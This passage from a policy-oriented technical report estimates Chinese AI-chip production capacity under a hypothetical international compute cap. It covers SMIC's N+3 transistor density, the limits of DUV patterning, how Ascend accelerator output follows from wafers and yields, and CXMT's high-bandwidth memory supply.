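| Pitch of the third metal layer (M2) | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

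The N+2 density is calculated from the size of its cells, assuming that nothing else about the layout changed. It implies that density rose by about 22% from N+2 to N+3. The finished chips are consistent with this. The Kirin 9030's mid-sized processor cores have almost the same design as the previous model's, but each takes up about 22% less area.

SMIC made the M0 layer with SAQP, judging by the cross-sections. Its 32.5 nm pitch is too fine for double patterning, and the line widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm, as they would after small errors in two rounds of spacers. The fins, at a pitch of about 32 nm, also fit SAQP, starting from lines printed at a 128 nm pitch. But M1 and M2 are right at the limit of double patterning, so SMIC seems to have used SAQP, the harder method, only where it had to.

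Much of the density came from rearranging the cells. SMIC uses two fins per transistor, where the first processes of this type had three or four, and leaves only a narrow gap between neighbouring cells. TSMC's N6 does both too. Unlike N6, SMIC's process also places the electrical contact directly over the working part of the gate instead of off to one side. This makes the cell shorter without requiring finer lithography.

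### Why a fine metal pitch doesn't make a 5 nm process

The M0 pitch of N+3 is tighter than the 36 nm pitch in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which use the far more advanced 18A process. It is also close to the typical pitch of 5 nm-class chips, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei patent reveals 3nm-class process technology plans* gives as 30–32 nm. Someone who looked only at M0 pitch could conclude that SMIC had caught up.

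M0 mostly carries short connections inside a cell. A chip's density depends on the width and height of its cells, and on whether the layers above M0 have room to connect them all. Intel can space its M0 lines further apart because it delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves the front free for signals. Its densest 18A cells hold about 60% more transistors per square millimetre than SMIC's N+3 cells.

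TSMC's 5 nm process has cells 210 nm high, compared with 228 nm for N+3, and a tighter gate pitch. Published figures for the TSMC process's density differ. Before it reached volume production, SemiWiki estimated 185 million transistors per square millimetre, assuming an M2 pitch of 28 nm. Chen later calculated an M2 pitch of 35 nm from the cell height measured in an Apple processor. Ahmad and Wagner treat a density of about 138 million as equal to TSMC's 5 nm. N+3 is therefore about 82% as dense as TSMC's 5 nm process, rather than the 61% implied by SemiWiki's estimate.

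The gap with TSMC's newer processes is larger. Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimeter and TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, at 224 million. At these densities, SMIC needs about twice as much silicon for the same number of transistors. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly a twofold lead through 2030.

A factor of two is a serious commercial handicap, but it is a small part of the roughly 26-fold difference between Nvidia's output and Huawei's in 2026. It doesn't explain most of the difference between individual accelerators either. Nvidia's B300 is rated at 6.75 times the speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 has about twice the area of logic silicon and, because it uses a 5 nm-class process, about 1.2 times the density. Together these account for a factor of about 2.4. The remaining factor of nearly three comes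 from Nvidia's design, clock speeds and power supply, although a better manufacturing process helps with some of those too.

Energy efficiency is harder to compare. Ahmad and Wagner report that one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which is 5.4 times as much work per unit of energy. However, Apple's core is made on a newer TSMC process, and small, low-power cores are usually more efficient than large, fast ones. A fairer comparison is with the fast core in Apple's M1, a 2020 chip made on TSMC's 5 nm process. It draws about the same power as the Kirin core and is 57% faster. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, mostly because of its design, and its clock speed is about 16% higher.

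An accelerator made on N+3 would therefore probably use much less than five times the energy of Nvidia's 5 nm-class chips for the same work, though neither phone comparison measures this directly. N+3 also wasn't a uniform improvement on N+2. The Kirin 9030's smallest cores became 45% more efficient at integer work, while its mid-sized cores became 7% less efficient. A holdout government could compensate for lower efficiency by using more electricity, but it would need to build the power supply and cooling as well as the chips.

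### How far DUV can still go

SMIC has not published a process roadmap, so Ahmad and Wagner used the dimensions of N+3 to work out what it could plausibly do next. For N+4, they project a cell height of 198 nm and a gate pitch of 54 nm, which would give 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre. That density would match TSMC's 5 nm process and exceed N+3's by about 22%. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to use N+4.

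Each of the changes has a precedent, but making them all at once would be difficult. Intel reached a similar gate pitch without EUV, and both Intel and TSMC have narrowed the gap between the two types of transistor in a cell. M2 would have to shrink to about 35 nm, which needs self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). M1 would also need SAQP at 36 nm, unless SMIC relaxed it to 54 nm and accepted less room for wiring. N+4 could therefore need quadruple patterning on up to three metal layers, compared with one on N+3.

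At the 2019 conference, TSMC showed two versions of its 5 nm cell, one for EUV and one for DUV. Chen calculated that both were 210 nm high, but that the EUV version had six lines at a pitch of 35 nm and the DUV version had 5.5 at 38 nm. The wider pitch meant that the DUV version could use double patterning. Chen thought this might be one of the easier ways for Chinese companies to reach 5 nm, and that they might not be able to go any further.

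Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could go further, to a hypothetical N+5 process with 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre. That is similar to the high-performance version of Intel's 18A and 44% denser than N+3. Most of the improvement would come from moving power lines and some contacts to the back of the wafer, which would let SMIC widen several pitches on the front. But SMIC would need to thin each wafer and align new structures on its back with transistors on the front, neither of which N+3 requires. Beyond N+5, stacking logic dies may be a more attractive way to add transistors than making the transistors smaller.

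The optics would allow finer lines than any of these processes need. SAQP can reach a pitch of 19 nm, and SMIC aims for 24 nm in its patent application. At 24 nm, chentfred calculates a cell height of 156 nm, within the range of TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes. A Huawei application from 2022 describes a 21 nm pitch with four exposures, according to Notebookcheck. Patent applications are weak evidence of what a company can manufacture, since it can file one without a working chip or an acceptable yield. Chentfred also thinks SMIC's application is meant to give designers more flexibility, with somewhat lower density.

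The practical limit is therefore economic. Experts interviewed in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) doubt that further advances with DUV would be economically viable, because of their effect on cost, yield and die size. N+3 may already be unviable, since heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* describes it as expensive and probably dependent on subsidies.

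These are good reasons to doubt that SMIC could compete with TSMC for customers who can choose between them. They matter less for a holdout state under a cap, because its companies would have few other places to buy accelerators. The Chinese government already overrides commercial considerations in this industry. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to its domestic competitor Hua Hong because the government told it to. This licensing would also make measures aimed at SMIC alone less effective.

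Even a government that doesn't care about profit has a limited number of machines to allocate. Moving from N+3 to N+4 would give SMIC 22% more transistors per wafer, but if the additional steps cut its output of good wafers by more than 18%, it would make fewer transistors in total. A state that wanted as much computing power as possible within a year or two might do better to stay with N+3 and make more wafers.

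Finer printing can't make a holdout's output grow fast enough to overtake the capped states. If SMIC reached N+5 in five years, its transistor density would rise by less than 8% a year, while the earlier calculation of when a holdout would overtake them assumed that its output doubled every year. Better chip designs could help somewhat, but most of the growth would have to come from more wafers, higher yields and more memory.

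## Estimating Huawei's Ascend output from wafers and yields

SMIC can probably make enough logic dies for several times as many Ascend accelerators as Huawei will finish in 2026. SMIC's yield is poorly known, but this conclusion holds for most guesses about it. The Ascend 950s that Huawei is expected to finish in 2026 would need about 7% of SMIC's advanced wafers if a third of the dies worked, and about a quarter if only a tenth did.

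### Turning wafers into accelerators

A year's output follows from the wafers a fab starts:

$$\text{accelerators a year} = \frac{12 \times W \times N \times Y}{n} \times P$$

Here W is wafer starts per month, N is the number of dies that fit on a wafer, and Y is the die yield. Each accelerator contains n logic dies, and P is the packaging yield, the share of assembled packages that work.

Geometry fixes N. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives too high a number, because rectangles don't fit neatly around the edge of a disc. A standard approximation for a wafer of diameter d and dies of area A corrects for this:

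$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

The Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, according to Epoch AI, and a 300 mm wafer holds about 143 such dies. Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and only 80 of these dies fit on a wafer.

Large dies also fail more often. Suppose that fatal defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square millimetre. The chance that a die has none is

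$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

Doubling a die's area therefore squares its yield, so if half of the small dies work, only a quarter of the large ones do. Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor, assuming a 70% yield. That implies one fatal defect for every 384 mm² of wafer. At the same defect density, the yield would be about 35% for a 400 mm² die, 18% for 665 mm² and 12% for 800 mm².

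If SMIC gave 20,000 wafers a month to the Ascend 950, it would start 240,000 wafers a year, with room for 34 million dies. At a 35% yield, 12 million would work, enough for 6 million accelerators. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI uses for earlier Ascends, 4.8 million would be left after packaging.

| Die yield | Pairs of good dies a year from 20,000 wafers a month | Accelerators after packaging losses |
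|---|---|---|
| 35% | 6.1 million | 4.8 million |
| 20% | 3.4 million | 2.7 million |
| 10% | 1.7 million | 1.4 million |
| 5% | 0.9 million | 0.7 million |

The formula divides by the number of dies in an accelerator and doesn't multiply their yields together, because the fab can test each die before packaging and discard the bad ones without wasting good ones. This makes small dies attractive. At the defect density above, a wafer gives about 25 pairs of working 400 mm² dies but only 8 working 800 mm² dies, although each accelerator would contain the same amount of silicon.

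Epoch AI thinks yield is also the likely reason Huawei used smaller dies in the 950 than in the 910C. The 910C is faster, at about 0.79 H100-equivalents compared with 0.5 for the 950, but a wafer gives only 7 pairs of 910C dies. If SMIC's defect density is the same for both, a wafer of 950 dies would supply about 2.3 times as much computing power as a wafer of 910C dies.

Accelerators are also finished months after their wafers are started. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished accelerator, and SMIC's logic wafers may take longer because of multipatterning. If they took eight months, the accelerators finished in 2027 would come from wafers started between May 2026 and April 2027. With capacity growing by a third each year, output would be about 17% below what the fab's current capacity implied, compared with 11% for a five-month lag. This is a minor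 correction to an annual estimate, but the lag would matter more if a government suddenly switched its fabs from phone chips to accelerators, because the first extra accelerators would take most of a year to arrive.

### How bad SMIC's yield could be

The 70% is an assumption. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and Epoch AI chose the number to show how quickly yield falls with die size, not to estimate how well SMIC's fabs work. It is also a number for the wrong process. SMIC makes the Kirin 9020 on N+2, while the Ascend 950, on Epoch AI's account, uses the newer and more difficult N+3. Small changes in the assumption make a large difference to big dies:

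| Assumed yield of a 137 mm² phone die | 400 mm² die | 665 mm² die | 800 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 60% | 54% |
| 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| 30% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

However, the exponential formula usually underestimates the yield of large dies. Defects tend to cluster, so several often fall on one die and leave neighbouring dies intact. A common alternative that allows for moderate clustering is Y = (1 + AD/2)⁻². If 70% of the phone dies worked, this formula would predict yields of 41% for a 400 mm² die and 22% for an 800 mm² die. Accelerator designers can also include spare cores and switch off faulty ones, which makes some defective dies usable.

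The fullest public forecast of Huawei's production, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025), gives a rough check. It calls the yields of SMIC's 7 nm-class processes poor and describes the yields it uses as conservative. It estimates that Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it used all of China's leading-edge logic capacity and had unlimited memory. That would take 10 million good dies. If SMIC ran 60,000 advanced wafers a month, as the report estimates for 2026, it would need a yield of about 17%, or 22% if a fifth of the packages failed. The 70% assumption predicts 18% for a die of that size. Two sets of analysts therefore assume similar yields, but neither has shown a measurement from inside a fab.

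The most direct challenge to these numbers comes from TechInsights, the company that took the Kirin 9030 apart. *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 will not be a viable way to make AI chips for data centres. It argues that yields will be low because the process is new and limited by DUV, and because data-centre chips are much larger than phone chips. This seems to contradict Epoch AI, which has SMIC making both the Ascend 950 and its successor, the 960, on N+3.

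Specifying the die size resolves part of the disagreement. If only half of N+3's phone-sized dies worked, 98% of 800 mm² dies would fail, and TechInsights would clearly be right. But 13% of 400 mm² dies would still work, enough for 1.8 million Ascend 950s a year from 20,000 wafers a month. "Viable" also has a commercial meaning here. TechInsights allows that China might keep developing the process for national pride without commercial success, and a government facing a cap would have a much stronger motive.

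Huawei appears to be making the 950 in quantity. At its annual conference in September 2026, the company said that large 950 systems were already in commercial use at scale, as 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports. The announcement doesn't settle which process SMIC uses, and Epoch AI cites no teardown of the 950. For estimating output, though, the name of the process matters much less than die size and defect density.

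### How many wafers SMIC has

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this estimate conservative. SMIC is not short of wafers by the AI industry's standards. The four largest American designers of AI chips used about 33,000 a month in 2025, though they got far more computing power from each one.

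SMIC's accounts allow only a loose check, because they don't separate 7 nm from older nodes. *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* (张, 2026) puts SMIC's total capacity in the third quarter of 2026 at about 1.117 million wafers a month, counted as 8-inch wafers. A 12-inch (300 mm) wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so 60,000 advanced wafers a month would be about 12% of the total, which is plausible for a company that mostly makes older kinds of chip.

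Huawei also needs these wafers for phone chips. It said in October that it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. If each contained a 137 mm² die and 70% of the dies worked, those products required about 310,000 wafers, or between 8,000 and 9,000 a month over three years. The estimate is crude because some of the products probably contain smaller chips. Still, the same wafers could yield about 2 million Ascend 950s a year after packaging losses, more than Huawei's expected output of accelerators in 2026.

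Patel and colleagues think Huawei could make that switch fairly easily. Smaller phone dies make better business sense while yields are poor, which is why SMIC gave Ascend a low share of its capacity in 2025. But Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for Huawei to keep making so many phone chips, since other Chinese phone companies, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can buy processors from TSMC. They also believe Huawei probably still gets networking chips and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for accelerators.

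That relief depends on other countries allowing it or failing to notice it. If the states behind a cap also stopped TSMC from serving Chinese customers, Chinese phones and networking equipment would need SMIC's wafers as well. The government could still put accelerators first, but China would then have fewer or worse phones. Because it would have less slack than today, 20,000 wafers a month for accelerators is probably a safer assumption for a holdout's first year than SMIC's whole capacity.

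### Huawei's own fabs

Huawei may also be building a second source of wafers. Patel and colleagues believe it owns and operates a network of fabs, some of them outside the export controls. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27% more than the year before. That made it the fourth-largest buyer in the world, two years after it had bought almost nothing. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created to copy foreign machines, has raised $2.8 billion.

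For comparison, 张 reports that SMIC's capital spending on all its fabs was $1.84 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.09 billion in the third, a rate of about $5.9 billion a year. Huawei's equipment budget is therefore large enough to build fabs on SMIC's scale. Patel and colleagues mention reports that the Huawei fabs could together outproduce SMIC by 2026. However, machines take time to install and a new process takes longer to yield well, and in 2026 Epoch AI still treats SMIC as the source of Huawei's logic dies. It seems best to leave these fabs out of an estimate for 2026 and to treat them, along with SMIC's licensing of its processes to Hua Hong, as serious reasons why estimates for 2028 could be too low.

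### How many Ascends Huawei has made

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. They dismissed a reported figure of 200,000 as far too low. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025, but its estimate is not fully independent because it takes several inputs from SemiAnalysis.

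For 2026, Epoch AI adds up what each source of memory could support:

| Model | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000, smuggled HBM for 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

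The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million, which Epoch AI treats as support for its total. But half of Epoch AI's total is the 950PR, and that number also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. If Huawei missed its plan, both figures would be wrong. The smuggled memory is the most speculative part of the estimate, as Epoch AI says.

Ascend output in 2024 and 2025 is poor evidence of what Chinese fabs can do, because TSMC made many of the dies. Huawei ordered them through another company, Sophgo, in violation of export controls, and spent about $500 million on 7 nm wafers, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million dies obtained this way. They don't say exactly how many went into finished accelerators, but shipments set an upper limit. The accelerators shipped in 2025 needed about 1.5 million dies, and those shipped in 2024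 needed between 0.5 and 0.8 million. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei used between 2.5 and 2.8 million dies over the two years. The TSMC stockpile could therefore have supplied every Ascend shipped in both years without any dies from SMIC.

SMIC was also making Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they expected many to sit unused because Huawei had no memory to package with them. They expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. If they were right about both, Huawei started 2026 with enough spare dies for all the 910Cs in the table, and SMIC would have needed to start new wafers only for the 950s. This makes the 950 the first real test of Chinese logic production at this scale. Producing over a million of them in a year would be strong evidence that SMIC could supply a holdout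 state.

### Whether wafers or memory limit the total

Making those 950s wouldn't strain SMIC's capacity unless its yield was very low. After allowing for packaging losses, 1.07 million of them need about 2.7 million good dies. SMIC would have to start 4,400 wafers a month at a 35% yield, 15,600 at 10%, and about 31,000 at 5%. If Huawei had 20,000 wafers a month, logic dies would become the bottleneck only at a yield below 8%. If the spare dies for the 910Cs don't exist, making those chips too would take another 6,300 wafers a month at the 18% yield estimated earlier.

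This fits a 2025 forecast by Patel and colleagues that memory would replace SMIC as the bottleneck by the end of that year. They saw further support for this in trade talks, where Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

Reports from 2026 still describe a logic shortage. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES, reports that SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate constraint on China's attempt to replace Nvidia than the ability to design chips. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). Zhao expects the supply of AI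 memory to roughly match demand after that, while computing chips may stay scarce.

These reports contradict the forecast less than they seem to. Zhao was speaking about the whole industry, and the AI-related demand that SMIC highlighted was for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, most of which don't need a 7 nm process. Liang and Li compare wafers with design ability, not with memory. And Huawei could have plenty of wafers while fourteen smaller companies competed for the rest.

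Logic may also have become scarcer since Patel and colleagues wrote. They considered the slower kinds of memory unsuitable for leading language models and for running models at large scale, and forecast that without more foreign HBM Huawei couldn't make even 1 million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI's count of 750,000 Ascends with HBM is consistent with that. But Huawei has since added the 950PR, which uses wafers but isn't constrained by the HBM limit. If Huawei and its rivals made many more accelerators like it, wafers could become the limit, at a much higher level of output than today's.

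Huawei's rivals include Cambricon, whose chips are popular with the TikTok owner ByteDance, as well as Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and Moore Threads. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports MetaX's claim that its C600 went into mass production in May 2026 using an entirely domestic process. Competition from these companies could limit Huawei's output, but it matters less to a cap, because a wafer that SMIC gives to Cambricon still becomes accelerators outside the agreement. Only wafers used for phones and other products reduce the national total of accelerators, and a government can reallocate those wafers by decree.

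If SMIC put 20,000 wafers a month into Ascend 950s at a 35% yield, and memory were no obstacle, Huawei could make about 2.4 million H100-equivalents a year. That is slightly more than Nvidia could make under a cap set at a tenth of its 2026 output. At a 10% yield, Huawei could make about 0.7 million. Supporters of a strict cap therefore can't rely on a shortage of logic dies to limit Huawei's output, unless they have evidence that SMIC's yields are far worse than outside analysts assume.

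### What Huawei's faster roadmap changes

Huawei brought forward the Ascend 960 after Epoch AI had built its model. Huawei's September 2025 plan scheduled the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 for a year later, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). In September 2026, Huawei split the 960 into two versions. The 960DT should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and the 960PR in the third quarter. The 970 is still due in 2028, and a 980 should follow in 2029, according to 财经网.

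*刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！* (李, 2026) reports that the 960DT is rated at 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, twice as many as the 950. This matches Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Doubling the speed of each accelerator and launching it nine months early may add very little to China's total computing power.

Since the 960 stays on N+3, Epoch AI expects most of the improvement to come from larger dies or more dies per package. If Huawei doubles the speed by using four 400 mm² dies instead of two, each wafer supplies half as many accelerators but the same total computing power. Using larger dies instead would be worse, because a larger share of them would be defective. Packaging more dies together is also harder, and each packaging failure wastes more good dies. Computing power per wafer would rise only to the extent that Huawei improved the design or SMIC improved its yield.

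The new model doesn't help much with memory either. Huawei's 960 system links 4,096 accelerators and has up to 1 petabyte of HBM, or roughly 244 gigabytes each. The version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026 has 96 gigabytes and half the speed. The 960DT would therefore provide about a fifth less computing power per gigabyte of HBM than the 950DT. If HBM remains the limit, switching to the 960 early would give Huawei fewer, faster accelerators with slightly less computing power in total, so the new dates are probably not a reason to raise Epoch AI's output estimate for 2027.

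A roadmap also gives the date a design will be ready, not the number of chips a factory can make. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up. According to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), the company said it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that join many accelerators into one machine, to more than 370 customers, but did not say how many chips each contained. If all of them were full-sized 910C systems with 384 accelerators, they would hold about 400,000 accelerators in total, which is well within the production estimates for 2025 and 2026 but does not confirm them.

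The networking is the part of the announcement most likely to add computing power. 李 reports that Huawei claims its new interconnect raises the utilisation of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators from 20% to 35%. If that held in real training runs, the same chips would do 75% more useful work, a bigger gain than SMIC could get from its next two manufacturing processes. But Huawei's comparison between systems of this size relies on a simulation, according to 财经网, so the improvement is best treated as a target for now.

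## Estimating the limit set by Chinese high-bandwidth memory

The supply of HBM limits Huawei's output more than the supply of logic dies from SMIC does, and probably will until about 2028. After that, the limit will depend on how well Chinese companies learn to stack memory, how many wafers the government makes them use for it, and whether buyers will accept accelerators with slower memory.

### How companies make HBM

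HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* names three ingredients: the DRAM dies that hold the data, a base die that routes signals in and out of the stack, and the packaging that binds the dies together. The steps are roughly these:

1. A memory fab makes a wafer of DRAM dies, which are larger than those for ordinary DRAM.
2. Machines etch deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fill them with copper. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry signals and power between the layers.
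3. The manufacturer glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, so that the stack stays thin.
4. It tests the dies, saws the wafer apart and discards the bad ones.
5. It stacks eight or twelve good dies on a base die, joins them with tiny solder bumps, and tests the finished stack.

CXMT needs to test its DRAM dies before stacking them. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that about 35% of the dies CXMT makes for eight-layer HBM3 are good. If CXMT stacked them untested, only one stack in about 4,400 would contain eight good dies.

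Even good dies can crack, warp or bond badly during stacking, and one failure usually ruins the whole stack. Wang and colleagues put CXMT's stacking yield at about 70%. If each layer in an eight-layer stack has the same chance of success, that chance is 95.6%, because 0.956⁸ is about 0.70. At that rate, 58% of twelve-layer stacks and 49% of sixteen-layer stacks would work. Yields for these taller stacks would probably be lower still, because heat and warping become harder to control.

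Multiplying 35% by 70% gives an overall yield of about 25%.

### Why EUV is not the main obstacle

CXMT makes most of its DRAM on its fourth-generation process, without EUV. Multipatterning is less of a handicap for DRAM than for logic, because memory patterns are so regular. Wang and colleagues think the fifth generation is also possible without EUV, though harder to design and fabricate, because Micron managed an equivalent process without it. Ma reports that CXMT announced mass production of that generation in September 2026. The chips it unveiled were phone memory, so the announcement doesn't show that the process works for HBM.

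Wang and colleagues' yield figures suggest that CXMT's DRAM dies are at least as big a problem as stacking, which they call the major obstacle. Perfect stacking would raise CXMT's output of HBM by 43%, while doubling the share of good dies to 70% would raise it by 100%. Wang and colleagues suspect that limited equipment and know-how are keeping that share low. EUV might help a little by removing some manufacturing steps, but CXMT's rivals made good DRAM for years without it.

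### From memory wafers to accelerators

The calculation resembles the one for logic, with a step added for stacking:

$$\text{accelerators} = \text{wafers} \times \frac{N \times Y_d}{L} \times Y_s \times \frac{P}{m}$$

N is the number of DRAM dies on a wafer, and Y_d is the share of those dies that work. L is the number of layers in a stack, and Y_s is the share of stacks that work. Each accelerator has m stacks, and P is the packaging yield.

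Suppose each DRAM die has an area of 140 mm². About 450 dies fit on a wafer, and 157 of them work. That is enough for nearly 20 eight-layer stacks, about 14 of which work. The version of the Ascend 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026 has four of these stacks, each with 24 gigabytes. One memory wafer therefore supplies enough memory for 3.4 accelerators, or about 2.75 after a fifth of the packages fail.

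Epoch AI takes its wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis, the firm for which Wang and colleagues write:

| End of year | CXMT wafers started for HBM each month | Share of CXMT's DRAM wafers | Share of CXMT's HBM that Epoch AI assigns to Huawei for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 2% | n/a |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% |

Huawei's share falls because its Chinese rivals will want more of the supply. Epoch AI also assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

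The table gives year-end rates, not annual averages, and accelerators appear five months after their wafers are started. Epoch AI says that allowing for both cuts its 2026 estimate by three quarters. A full year at 30,000 wafers a month would be 360,000 wafers, so only about 90,000 contribute to 2026 accelerator output. Huawei's 75% share plus XMC's contribution is equivalent to 76,500 wafers. At 2.75 accelerators per wafer, that is enough for about 210,000 accelerators.

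This estimate is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 240,000, out of the 1.5 million Ascends it expects in 2026. The match shows only that the estimate is consistent with yields near 25%, because a different die size would change the result. In 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make enough memory for 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but this isn't independent support because their firm also supplied Epoch AI's wafer numbers.

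Borecraft's blog post *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) puts the number of wafers CXMT is moving toward HBM3 much higher, at about 60,000. The lower figure fits CXMT's accounts better. According to Wang and colleagues, about 99% of the company's 2025 revenue came from ordinary DRAM, and the prospectus for its stock-market listing doesn't mention HBM.

### How much the 2028 forecast could move

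Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone could support about 1 million H100-equivalents of Ascends in 2028. If CXMT's wafer starts rise in a straight line between the dates in the table, about 726,000 of its wafers will feed the accelerators finished that year. Huawei would get the equivalent of 545,000, including XMC's share. With the same die size and packaging yield as before, its output would be as follows, in millions of H100-equivalents:

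| Overall HBM yield | 288 GB per H100-equivalent | 240 GB | 192 GB | 96 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 45% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The larger version of the 950DT needs 288 gigabytes of memory per H100-equivalent, the smaller one 192, and the upcoming 960DT about 240. Epoch AI's forecast of 1 million therefore seems to be based on yields improving to about 45%. If yields stayed at 25%, output would be little more than half the forecast.

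The last column matters most for a cap. Huawei can get more rated computing power from scarce memory by putting less of it beside each logic die. Nvidia already uses only about 70 gigabytes per H100-equivalent. At 96 gigabytes and a 45% yield, Huawei would pass the 2.3 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia could make under a one-tenth cap. But it would need more logic silicon, about 23,000 SMIC wafers a month if 35% of the 950-sized dies worked and about 80,000 if only 10% did. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2027 to be about 80,000 wafers a month, so logic could become the limit again.

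All these figures also depend on how much HBM CXMT chooses to make, and it has commercial reasons to make little. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and in the first quarter of 2026, when almost everything CXMT sold was ordinary DRAM, its operating margin was about 70%. A holdout government might accept lower profits to get more HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have capacity for about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If half of that went to HBM at today's 25% yield, CXMT would make about 29 million stacks a year, enough for 2.9 million H100-equivalents of the smaller 950DT.

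CXMT couldn't quickly convert its ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it hadn't yet built out the tools to do so, though they considered the conversion inevitable. Converting the lines would also leave China with fewer memory chips for its phones, PCs and servers during a worldwide shortage. China's HBM output is limited by conversion tools, yield and the government's willingness to pay, not by the number of DRAM wafers.

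### The optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI's scenario for 2030 starts with 2 million DRAM wafers a month across all of China and allocates 30% of them to HBM. That is 600,000 wafers a month, 18 times the level at the end of 2026. The scenario also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with four times the 8-bit speed of an H100 and 384 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI extrapolated these specifications from earlier models because Huawei hasn't published them. The result is 12–18 million H100-equivalents.

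Some of these assumptions are generous. Other estimates that Epoch AI cites put China's total at 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month, which would lower the range to 8–13 million. The 980 also has only about 95 gigabytes of memory per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 270 in Epoch AI's forecast for 2028. If Huawei's chips had roughly 270 gigabytes per H100-equivalent and China had the smaller number of wafers, the range would be 3–4.5 million.

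Even that is more than the 2.3 million H100-equivalents Nvidia could make if capped at a tenth of its 2026 output. For Huawei to fall below that level, yields would also have to be half what the scenario implies. Under a cap that strict, the optimistic assumptions affect when Huawei catches up more than whether it does so by about 2030. They matter more under a looser cap. If Nvidia could make half its 2026 output, or 11.5 million H100-equivalents, Huawei would match it in 2030 only if nearly everything went well.

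### Where Chinese production stands

These forecasts depend on CXMT soon making HBM in quantity, but it has so far missed its target dates. It planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had placed no orders for mass production. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 for the faster HBM3E because its customers wanted more competitive memory for 2027.

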